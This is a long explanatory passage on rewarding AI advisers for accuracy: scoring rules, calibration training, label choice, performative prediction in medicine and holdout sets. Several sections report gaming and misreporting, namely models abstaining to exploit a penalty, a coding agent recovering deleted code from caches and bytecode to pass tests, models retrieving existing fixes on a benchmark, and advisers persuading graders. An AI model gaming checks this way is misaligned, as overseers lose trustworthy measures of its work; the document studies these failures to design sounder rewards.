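The adviser controls the first term through the q it reports, and that term is zero only when q equals p. The second term depends on how much the adviser knows. It is 0.21 for a belief of 70% and 0.09 for a belief of 90%. The adviser can lower it by finding better evidence, but not by reporting more confidence than it has.

Squaring the error is essential. If the loss were simply the distance between the report and the outcome, an adviser that believed an event was 70% likely would have an expected loss of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%, so it would learn to round every belief to 0% or 100%.

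### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many language models learn from a cruder score, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Presenting the guess as fact doesn't lower its score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. They point out that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Their argument is mainly about the benchmarks companies use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

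One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The adviser then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above a threshold. Cursor's reward also sets a threshold, but for the chance of acceptance. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, deducting 3 points for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 75%.

A single confidence threshold suits an exam better than an adviser. A doctor might want to hear about a 5% chance of cancer, while a programmer would soon tire of warnings that are wrong 19 times out of 20. If the adviser states its confidence, each user can decide which warnings to act on.

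### Training models to state their confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to state its confidence, from 0 to 1, after each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A right answer at 80% confidence earned 1 − 0.04, or 0.96, while a wrong answer at the same confidence earned −0.64.

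If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports that chance honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then being honest about it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average gap was 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier loss to the reward reduced the gap to 3 points and barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.1%.

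A well-calibrated model can still be poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would also have been well calibrated on these questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model assigned higher confidence to the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful to an analyst but well short of reliable. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, its calibration gap was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained only to answer correctly.

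The details of the reward matter a great deal. Suppose a developer drops the point for a right answer and uses the Brier loss alone. A model can then answer "Unknown", state 0% confidence in that answer, and get a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested several such rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model. On a version of the same question set, the model's accuracy was:

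| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss makes the expected reward p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 50%. The model therefore earns more by giving up on a question it would probably get wrong, and accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. This is reward hacking, even though the labels are correct. The size of the effect is also hard to predict, since the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

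Training for calibration may lower accuracy even when the reward is sound. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three small models on maths problems. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, Damani and colleagues' reward lowered accuracy on maths by 2 points or less for two of the models, but by 7 points for the third. Lee and Lee's method has the model report a separate confidence in its reasoning. It penalises the model for any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and adds a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the 7 points. On unfamiliar tasks, the average calibration gap was about 50 points with the right-or-wrong reward, 20 to 28 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 16 to 19 with Lee and Lee's.

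These results come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, answering questions whose answers were already known. They strongly support scoring confidence as well as correctness. But the 16-point gap on unfamiliar tasks suggests that an adviser's stated confidence may be unreliable in a new hospital or a new kind of crisis, so developers should measure calibration again wherever they deploy the adviser.

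An adviser that chooses from a short fixed list may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of software that routes a message to one of several units. If the developer knows which unit was right, supervised learning can reduce the Brier loss across the whole list. Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen unit was right.

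### The label decides what the adviser learns

A proper scoring rule trains an adviser to report the probability of the label, whatever that label records. Suppose a certain faint shadow on a mammogram is cancer 40% of the time, but radiologists call it cancer only 10% of the time. A model trained on biopsies and follow-up will learn to predict 40%, while one trained on radiologists' readings will learn to predict 10% and will look perfectly calibrated if the developer tests it against more readings. Adding examples tends to average out individual doctors' random errors, but it doesn't correct the errors they share.

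A 2021 study of knee pain, which appears in slides from the National Academies, shows how much the choice of label can matter. Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a standard scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the study reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on a 100-point scale, and differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of that gap. One possible explanation was that most of the gap came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

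The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade. On X-rays from 1,295 other patients, its predictions accounted for 43% of the gap. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade missed. A network trained to copy the grade would probably not have learned to detect them.

When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. In a simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%.

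The study didn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Reported pain is the right label for only some kinds of advice. If a surgeon wants to know whether an operation will help, the label should be the patient's pain a year after surgery. Patients who report pain are describing a knee, not reacting to the software, so their reports aren't acceptance signals even though they come from people.

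Developers often pick the worse label because it is the one they have. According to the slides, every hospital's image archive has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays with a record of the patient's pain are much harder to find. The same problem occurs with labels other than doctors' opinions. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, describes an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The cost figures were real, but they measured spending rather than need, and the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

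### Wording that nobody scores

Even with the right label, the usual reward covers only part of what the user reads. Damani and colleagues' formula uses the answer, the stated confidence and the truth. Two reports that both put the chance of a ceasefire at 30% therefore get the same score, even if one sets out the evidence on each side and the other opens with a vivid account of how the last ceasefire collapsed and leaves out the talks now under way.

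Training on ground truth doesn't reward the model for slanting its reports, but habits from earlier training can remain because it doesn't reward dropping them either. If the developer adds a reward for explanations that users like, the wording is again trained on acceptance, and only the number is still trained on ground truth. The wording matters because even a neutral explanation can make people follow the AI more often, as Marusich and colleagues found.

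The simplest protection is to show the probability with a fixed set of facts and no free text. This removes useful detail, since a programmer can't fix a bug from a percentage. People could instead check each factual statement in the explanation and look for omissions, which extends the ground truth beyond the verdict but takes much more work.

### Labels that the adviser can influence

A panel's verdict counts as ground truth only if the panel hasn't seen the advice. If its members read the adviser's explanation before they vote, the verdict partly depends on whether the explanation convinced them. The adviser can then earn reward by persuading the panel, much as an adviser trained on user acceptance can by persuading the user.

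Developers have a strong reason to take this risk. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* puts the cost of expert labels for a large dataset at around a million dollars, and the work can take years. Having an AI draft the labels and experts correct them is cheaper. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, another 2026 review, found that 35% of the datasets it covered used this method, while people labelled 60% by hand.

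*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a system of this kind for finding signs of diabetic eye disease. The experts always start from the AI's label. The paper warns that they may accept a confident but wrong one, but doesn't measure how often they did.

*Digital Registrar* (2026) did run a comparison, with more reassuring results. Two pathologists extracted information from 893 cancer reports using an AI's draft answers, and a third settled their disagreements. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. A standard measure of agreement differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, so the drafts didn't seem to bias the labels in any consistent direction. But the task was to extract facts from written reports, where an expert can check a draft against the text. An expert judging a faint spot on a scan is more open to suggestion. The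 three pathologists were also co-authors of the study, and may have been more alert to the problem than hired annotators.

Replacing the panel with another language model leaves the weakness in place. Kalai and colleagues note that AI judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so an adviser could learn to get rewarded by writing long answers.

### Checks that the adviser can game

Flattery can't change the result of a software test, but a capable model may still pass the test without doing the intended work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes training a newer version of the company's coding agent. An AI first deleted a feature from a working program. Composer then had to write the feature again, and it earned a reward if the program's tests passed.

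In one case, Composer found a cache file that a Python tool had left behind, worked out its format, and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. The tests passed, so the labels were correct. But the training rewarded Composer for recovering deleted code, and Cursor wanted it to learn to write new code. Cursor discovered this with AI tools that monitored the training.

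The same thing happens when developers use such checks to measure a finished model. Cursor audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks based on real projects. In 63% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

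Opus had retrieved the fix in roughly 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14 points, so it could probably have solved many of them without retrieving the fix. But in training, a reward for passing the tests would still have reinforced the retrieval. An AI code reviewer could learn to do something similar if its training data included later versions of the program, because it could find each bug by looking up what the programmers went on to change.

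### Keeping the user's reaction out of the label

The procedure below draws on the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled medical devices, which the agency plans to finalize, according to MedTech Dive. Most of the guidance applies equally well to code and forecasts.

1. **Define the question and the label in advance.** "Cancer in either breast within 24 months, confirmed by a pathologist" is a usable definition. "A suspicious mammogram" isn't, because it describes somebody's reaction to the image.

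2. **Store the adviser's answer and probability before the user sees them.** If the adviser changes its answer after the user objects, score the original.

3. **Choose the cases without looking at the user's response.** Label all of them or a random sample, not just those where the user accepted the advice or complained. Outcomes will still be missing where nobody ordered the test. This is the problem of selective labels, and careful labelling can't solve it.

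4. **Hide the advice and the user's response from whoever establishes the fact.** Indirect traces count too. A radiologist's report may repeat the AI's finding, and a note in the code may read "fixed as the bot suggested".

5. **Have at least two people judge each uncertain case separately, and a third settle disagreements.** The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions. It also asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their labels and their plan for missing or unclear results. If the evidence doesn't settle a case, mark it as unresolved. Don't fill the gap with the user's verdict.

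6. **Calculate the reward from the stored answer and the label alone.** Use a proper scoring rule for probabilities, and keep a separate reward for correctness if the model also chooses the answer. Apply the same rule when deciding which version to release, since acceptance can influence the product at that stage too, as it did with the GPT-4o update.

7. **Check the labels and the adviser on fresh cases.** Keep the test cases away from the developers, and take them from different hospitals or software projects. Have experts relabel a sample without any AI assistance to see whether the answers change. If a computer does the checking, seal off old versions and leftover files, and read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts to see how the adviser earned its score.

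## What happens to ground truth once people act on the advice?

Once people act on an adviser's warnings, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without them. A correct warning can look like a false alarm in the training data because people prevented the harm it predicted, and a harmful prediction can look accurate because it helped bring about the predicted outcome. The most reliable remedy is to withhold the advice from a randomly chosen group and retrain on their outcomes, but in medicine that means deliberately treating some patients without information that might help them.

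### A correct warning can look like a false alarm

The QRISK3 score estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins, and if the drugs work, fewer high-scoring patients fall ill. If a developer then retrains the score on these patients' records, people with the same risk factors seem to do fairly well, so the new version underestimates the risk for similar patients in future, as Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*.

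Every label in those records may be correct, but the records show what happens to patients after a doctor has seen the score. The next doctor needs to know what will happen to her patient if she doesn't act.

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a change in the data that the model itself causes. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution, D(θ), depends on the model's weights, θ, so installing a new model also changes the data on which the hospital will later judge it. The survey adds that this can happen without anyone gaming the model. Doctors who respond to the model as they should will also change the data.

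Scotland has had to deal with this problem in SPARRA, a national score that estimates residents' risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors can look up the score. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already see version 3. Suppose version 3 gave high scores to people with a certain risk factor, and doctors followed them up more closely as a result. In the new data, that factor might no longer seem dangerous. Version 4 would then lower these people's scores, and doctors might withdraw the care that had been keeping them out of hospital.

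### A stable prediction can still mislead

Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily fix this. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors give treatment in proportion to the predicted risk, the prediction might settle at 30%. A prediction of 30% leads to milder treatment, which leaves the patient at a real risk of 30%. The prediction matches the outcome, so retraining has nothing to correct, even though full treatment would have cut the risk to 10%.

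One simple rule that produces these numbers is that doctors give full treatment at a predicted risk of 60% and proportionally less below that. Full treatment lowers the risk by 40 points, so if the model predicts a risk q, the patient's real risk is

0.5 − 0.4 × (q/0.6) = 0.5 − 0.67q.

If the developer retrains after each round, that real risk becomes the next prediction:

| Round | Predicted risk | Share of full treatment | Real risk |
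|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 65% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 40% | 34% |
| Eventually | 30% | 50% | 30% |

In round 2, patients like this one get a third as much treatment as in round 1, because the treatment in round 1 worked.

The predictions settle only because doctors respond to them moderately. If doctors gave full treatment at a predicted risk of 30%, the prediction would swing between 10% and 37% forever. This fits a general result. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reports that retraining reaches a fixed point if the model has only a small influence on the data. The paper also studies strong influence, assuming that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. But a fixed point only means that the prediction matches the outcomes that follow when doctors act on it. A doctor deciding whether to treat this patient needs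 the 50% figure, which the stable model doesn't supply.

### A harmful model can look accurate

A heart-attack warning tends to make itself less likely to come true, because doctors treat the patients at highest risk. When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may instead reserve it for the patients most likely to do well. A prediction that a patient will die can then help cause the death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model used this way can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

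They measure accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve). If you pick one patient who survived and one who died, the AUC is the chance that the model gave the survivor the better prognosis, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients then has worse outcomes than before.

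Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The side effects are severe, so the hospital starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to survive for six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example the slow-growing ones don't respond at all, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

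With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUC rises because the two groups' chances of survival now differ more, which makes survivors easier to identify.

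The proof covers a deliberately simple setting. There is one yes-or-no fact about the patient, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model arrives, the hospital treats everybody or nobody. Afterwards it treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, a change in AUC can mean either benefit or harm:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
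|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the bottom row. The top row includes a successful heart-attack score, whose AUC falls because doctors prevent many of the heart attacks it predicts. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw that score and keep the radiotherapy score. Accuracy on historical data does not prevent harm either, because the proof does not depend on that accuracy.

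van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with treatment effects they considered realistic. Harmful self-fulfilling models turned up in ordinary conditions, sometimes with the AUC rising by more than 0.1. That shows the problem doesn't need extreme numbers, but not how often it occurs in hospitals, where models use many features and doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody. The motive for such policies is real, though. Doctors have a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer, the Manchester score, that is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from futile treatment.

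### Well calibrated before and after

The AUC measures only ranking, so a hospital might check calibration instead. In the radiotherapy example, this would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But a helpful model would fail the same check. If a score predicts a 50% risk of a heart attack and doctors respond with treatment that lowers the risk to 10%, the score is then badly calibrated.

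van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its use hasn't changed the outcome it predicts. The argument is short. Calibration before deployment means that the prediction for a group of patients equals their average outcome under the old treatment policy. Calibration afterwards means that it equals their average outcome under the new policy. The two averages must therefore be the same. But the difference between them is

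(change in the share of the group treated) × (effect of the treatment on that group),

so one of these factors must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to the outcome.

The paper's conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If the hospital had used the same predictions to stop radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also relies on each prediction applying to only one kind of patient. If many kinds of patient shared a prediction, gains for some could cancel out losses for others.

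Still, the result is a problem for anyone who monitors a medical model by checking whether its predictions remain accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European regulators relied mostly on such monitoring. They argue that hospitals should also track changes in treatment and patient outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the examples so far, someone eventually recorded the outcome, even though the advice had changed it. With selective labels, some outcomes go unrecorded because people test only the advice they accept.

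Suppose software marks 1,000 spots on mammograms, of which 200 are cancer. Radiologists accept 300 of the marks and order biopsies, which find 150 cancers. They reject the other 700, which include 50 cancers, and order no further tests. If the developer trains only on the biopsied spots, 50% of marked spots appear to be cancer, instead of the actual 20%. If the developer labels the untested spots as healthy, this trains the model to classify the 50 missed cancers as healthy. In both cases the radiologists' opinions affect the training data, which the developer was using biopsies to avoid.

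Selective labels can also bring back the incentive to persuade. If the software earns a point for each cancer that a biopsy confirms, a mark that the radiologist rejects earns nothing. The software can raise its reward by getting more marks accepted, even though each point requires a real cancer. A penalty for every biopsy that finds no cancer would discourage indiscriminate persuasion, but a correct mark would still earn nothing unless the radiologist accepted it.

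A developer can correct for this by testing a random sample of the rejected advice. If the hospital followed up 70 of the 700 rejected marks, it would expect to find about five cancers. Counting each of those 70 cases ten times would give about 50 cancers among all 700, which is the right number. The difficulty is persuading patients and radiologists to accept tests that the radiologist considers unnecessary.

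Data on treatments have the same gap. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to a pregnant woman never learns what would have happened to her without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that if doctors always prescribe aspirin to women with a certain medical history, the records contain no similar women who went without it. More data from the same doctors won't fill the gap unless their choices vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's risk.

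### How a holdout set works

A holdout set is a randomly chosen group of people whose cases are handled without the AI's advice, so their outcomes can serve as training data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested the idea for medical risk scores, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues later worked out the theory.

They apply it to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't want to give it to everybody. A score called ASPRE helps them choose. To update it with a holdout set, a health service would follow these steps:

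1. **Choose a group of pregnant women at random, shortly before the next update.** Random selection makes them similar to everyone else, and choosing them late keeps the data recent.
2. **Don't calculate their scores.** Doctors treat them as they would if the score didn't exist, and can still prescribe aspirin.
3. **Record which of them develop pre-eclampsia.**
4. **Fit the new version of the score to this group alone.**
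5. **Use the new version for other women, and choose a fresh group before the next update.**

The new score estimates a woman's risk under ordinary care without the score. This is lower than her risk with no treatment, since doctors will give some women aspirin on their own judgment. A doctor needs this estimate when deciding whether to do more than usual.

A health service could hold out individual patients or whole hospitals. If it holds out individuals, a doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may learn what the model looks for and apply that knowledge to the held-out patients. Holding out hospitals avoids this, but a few hospitals may not represent the rest of the country. Chislett and colleagues also consider asking for volunteers but warn that volunteers tend to differ from other patients, which would bias the new model.

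A holdout set doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. If a radiologist working without the software never orders a biopsy, the spot on the mammogram still has no label. Holdout sets work best for outcomes that become apparent on their own, such as pre-eclampsia or an emergency admission.

### How many people to hold out

Held-out patients lose the benefit of the score, so the group shouldn't be too large. If it is too small, the new score will be inaccurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of holding out n patients from a population of N as

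k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average loss per patient without the score, measured in cases of disease, deaths or money, and k₂(n) is the same average with a score trained on n people. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best group size is the one at which adding one more person causes as much loss as it prevents.

They also prove a result about large populations. If cost means the extra harm compared with using a perfect score, the total cost per year needs to grow no faster than N to the power 2/3. When the population is eight times larger, this limit is only four times larger, so the limit per patient halves. To achieve this, the developer has to make the holdout set proportional to N^(1/3) and also increase the number of updates per year in proportion to N^(1/3). Three costs then grow at the same rate:

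- **Care without the score:** N^(1/3) patients at each of N^(1/3) updates, which multiplies to N^(2/3).
- **Errors from limited training data:** N patients, each with an expected cost proportional to 1/N^(1/3).
- **Errors because risks have changed since the last update:** N patients, with a gap between updates proportional to 1/N^(1/3).

Two alternatives are never updating the score and retraining it on patients whose doctors have seen it. With both, losses grow at least in proportion to the number of patients, N, because the typical error never shrinks towards zero.

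The proof assumes that patients' risks change gradually over time. It also assumes that the squared error due to limited data falls in proportion to 1/n, that harm is proportional to the score's squared error, and that patients are independent and arrive at a steady average rate. The frequent updates are essential because, on a fixed schedule, changes in risk between updates make the harm under the holdout method grow in proportion to N as well.

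The result is also limited in practice because frequent updates need outcomes that arrive quickly. Pre-eclampsia appears within months, but updating a score for ten-year heart risk would require held-out patients to be treated without the score for ten years. By then, their data would reflect the medicine of a decade ago.

For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per update. Two estimation methods gave best holdout sizes of 10,271 and 13,313 women, about 2.6% and 3.3% of the total. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. The researchers advise choosing a group that is slightly too large rather than slightly too small, because the expected number of cases can rise faster when the group is too small.

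These figures are only illustrative because the team had no access to the original ASPRE data and instead combined published averages with synthetic patients. Its estimates imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the 10,271 held-out women over the five years.

### Why patients who went untreated can't stand in

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two reasons why a hospital's existing records of patients who received a score but no treatment don't work as the holdout set, even though using them would avoid withholding anything.

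The simpler problem is that even without ASPRE, doctors would prescribe aspirin to some women, so a group in which nobody took it doesn't show what happens under ordinary care.

The other is that doctors choose whom to leave untreated partly based on facts the model doesn't have. Suppose 100 women have identical medical records, and doctors without the score would treat none of them. Twenty mention to the doctor that their mothers had pre-eclampsia, which isn't in the record, and their risk is 30%. The other 80 have a risk of 5%, so the average is 10%. If the score alerts doctors to this group, they may ask more questions and give aspirin to the 20. A model trained on the women who remain untreated would then learn a risk of 5%, half the correct figure.

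If some doctors don't use the score, their patients could serve as a natural holdout set, provided that both the patients and the doctors' usual practice are typical. But doctors who ignore a new tool may well differ from their colleagues in other ways.

### Is it ethical to withhold the advice?

The objection to a holdout set is that it deliberately keeps doctors from seeing a score that might protect their patients. A patient who knew about the score would probably want the doctor to use it. Asking for consent would respect that wish, but it would turn the random sample into a group of volunteers.

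The usual defence of a randomized trial only partly applies here. In an ordinary trial, doctors don't know which treatment is better, so they don't knowingly put either group at a disadvantage. Chislett and colleagues point out that a health service updates a score because it believes the score helps. If the score doesn't help, there is no reason to use it on anyone.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because withholding the score confines the harm to a small group, while an outdated or wrongly retrained score harms patients throughout the population. Held-out patients can still have every treatment their doctor thinks they need. Chislett's team, which includes two of the same researchers, adds that a health service must either leave the score alone, retrain it without a holdout set or retrain it with one. Each choice is bad for somebody, so an objection to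 one isn't enough to rule it out.

The strength of the case for a holdout set depends on what the score is for. Chislett and colleagues consider one defensible for SPARRA, because an emergency admission may be months away and the score is a small part of what a family doctor considers. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which reassesses hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a condition that can kill quickly. Those patients are too ill to give meaningful consent, and a missing alert could be fatal. Even for scores like SPARRA, they warn that putting people in a holdout set without their consent could damage trust in the health system.

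I think the reply works for scores like SPARRA but leaves the hardest cases unsolved. An inaccurate sepsis score is more dangerous than an inaccurate admission score, so doctors often can't withhold the advice from the patients who most need an unbiased update.

How much patients lose when a score is withheld also depends on whether anyone acts on it. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which an accurate emergency-department score changed the treatment plan of only 1 in 644 patients. Withholding a score like that would do patients almost no harm, but it would also be largely unnecessary, because a score that nobody acts on hardly changes the outcomes.

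### Silent trials, randomized display and causal adjustment

Developers have other ways to separate a prediction from its consequences:

| Method | Who sees the advice | What the developer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody | How accurate the model is under ordinary care | It ends when the hospital starts using the model |
| Holdout set | Everyone's doctors, except those of a random group | What happens without the advice, for retraining | Held-out patients lose any benefit |
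| Randomized display | The doctors of a random group | How accurate the model is and whether the advice helps | The control group loses any benefit |
| Causal adjustment | Everyone's doctors | An estimate of what would have happened without the advice | It needs detailed records of treatments and the reasons for them |

In a silent trial, the software makes predictions about current patients but doesn't show them to anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends silent trials for checking whether a model works at a particular hospital, whether it works equally well for different groups, and how many alerts it would produce. Patients still get everything the hospital was already offering, so the ethical objection is much weaker. But a silent trial can't show whether doctors would use the advice well. Once the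 hospital launches the model, the same feedback affects new outcomes, and the data from the silent trial get older each year.

With randomized display, the software scores every patient but shows the scores to only some of the doctors. VUMC's *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) describes a trial of this kind at Vanderbilt, a US medical centre. A model calculated a daily risk score for every child in the hospital, and the researchers shared the scores with the teams treating a randomly chosen group of the children. The trial covered 17,000 hospitalizations over 15 months.

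In this design, comparing the groups' outcomes shows whether the advice helped, and comparing the hidden scores with the control group's outcomes shows whether the predictions were accurate. The control group can also serve as a holdout set for retraining. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that the control group gives an unbiased test of the model, but that using it alone is inefficient because it ignores everyone else's data.

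Randomized display is easiest to justify before a hospital adopts a score, when nobody yet knows whether it helps. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. A hospital that starts this way gets its first holdout set without withdrawing the score from patients whose care already used it.

In causal adjustment, the developer lets doctors see the score for every patient, records which treatments patients received, and uses statistics to estimate what would have happened if doctors hadn't seen the score. This requires records of every relevant treatment and every fact that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even a complete list of treatments wouldn't show which ones the score had prompted. A surgeon who decides against an operation after seeing a risk score may not know how much the score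 influenced the decision. Chislett and colleagues judged in 2024 that no area of health care collected good enough data for the method.

When a hospital acts on every score above a fixed threshold, it can use regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of the intervention. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, but only those above it get the intervention, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the intervention. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for models that change over time. The method estimates the effect on patients near the threshold, but provides little information about those with much higher or lower scores.

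If a programmer fixes a bug after a warning, someone can often still run the old version and check whether it crashes, but nobody can rerun a diplomatic crisis without the warning that led a government to act. Crises are also too rare for a large holdout set, and a minister would be very unlikely to agree to go without a warning of war so that the model could learn from the result. A counterfactual oracle is an adviser that earns rewards only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. It applies the same principle as a holdout set and faces the same difficulty.

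### Holdout sets in practice

Holdout sets for retraining still seem to be mostly a proposal. Hospitals have run many randomized trials of AI advice, but it is hard to find a published case from 2025 or 2026 of a hospital retraining a model already in use on a holdout set, and there may be none. Some hospitals may do it without publishing the results. Many probably don't need a holdout set yet, since the systematic review *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests that the models hospitals use often have no plan for updating.

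As a compromise for Scotland's SPARRA score, Liley and colleagues suggested showing doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores. If version 4 underestimated a group's risk because doctors had been looking after it, they would still see version 3's higher score. In the team's tests, the combined score was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than version 4 alone.

The compromise withholds nothing from anyone, and it guards against the more dangerous error of overlooking someone who needs care. But taking the higher of two scores will exaggerate some people's risk, and it relies on version 3, which dates from 2012. Version 3 may have the same fault, because SPARRA had already been in use for six years by then.

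## How does a counterfactual oracle work, and where does it fail?

A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it can't increase its reward by influencing readers. But it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ from what happens when people do read it. The design also fails if hidden answers leak, and it can't compare courses of action unless people sometimes try each one.

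### Accuracy can reward manipulation

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a mediator publishes an adviser's forecasts of a ceasefire, and confident forecasts bring both sides to the table. If the adviser announces a probability q, the real chance of a ceasefire becomes

0.2 + 0.6q.

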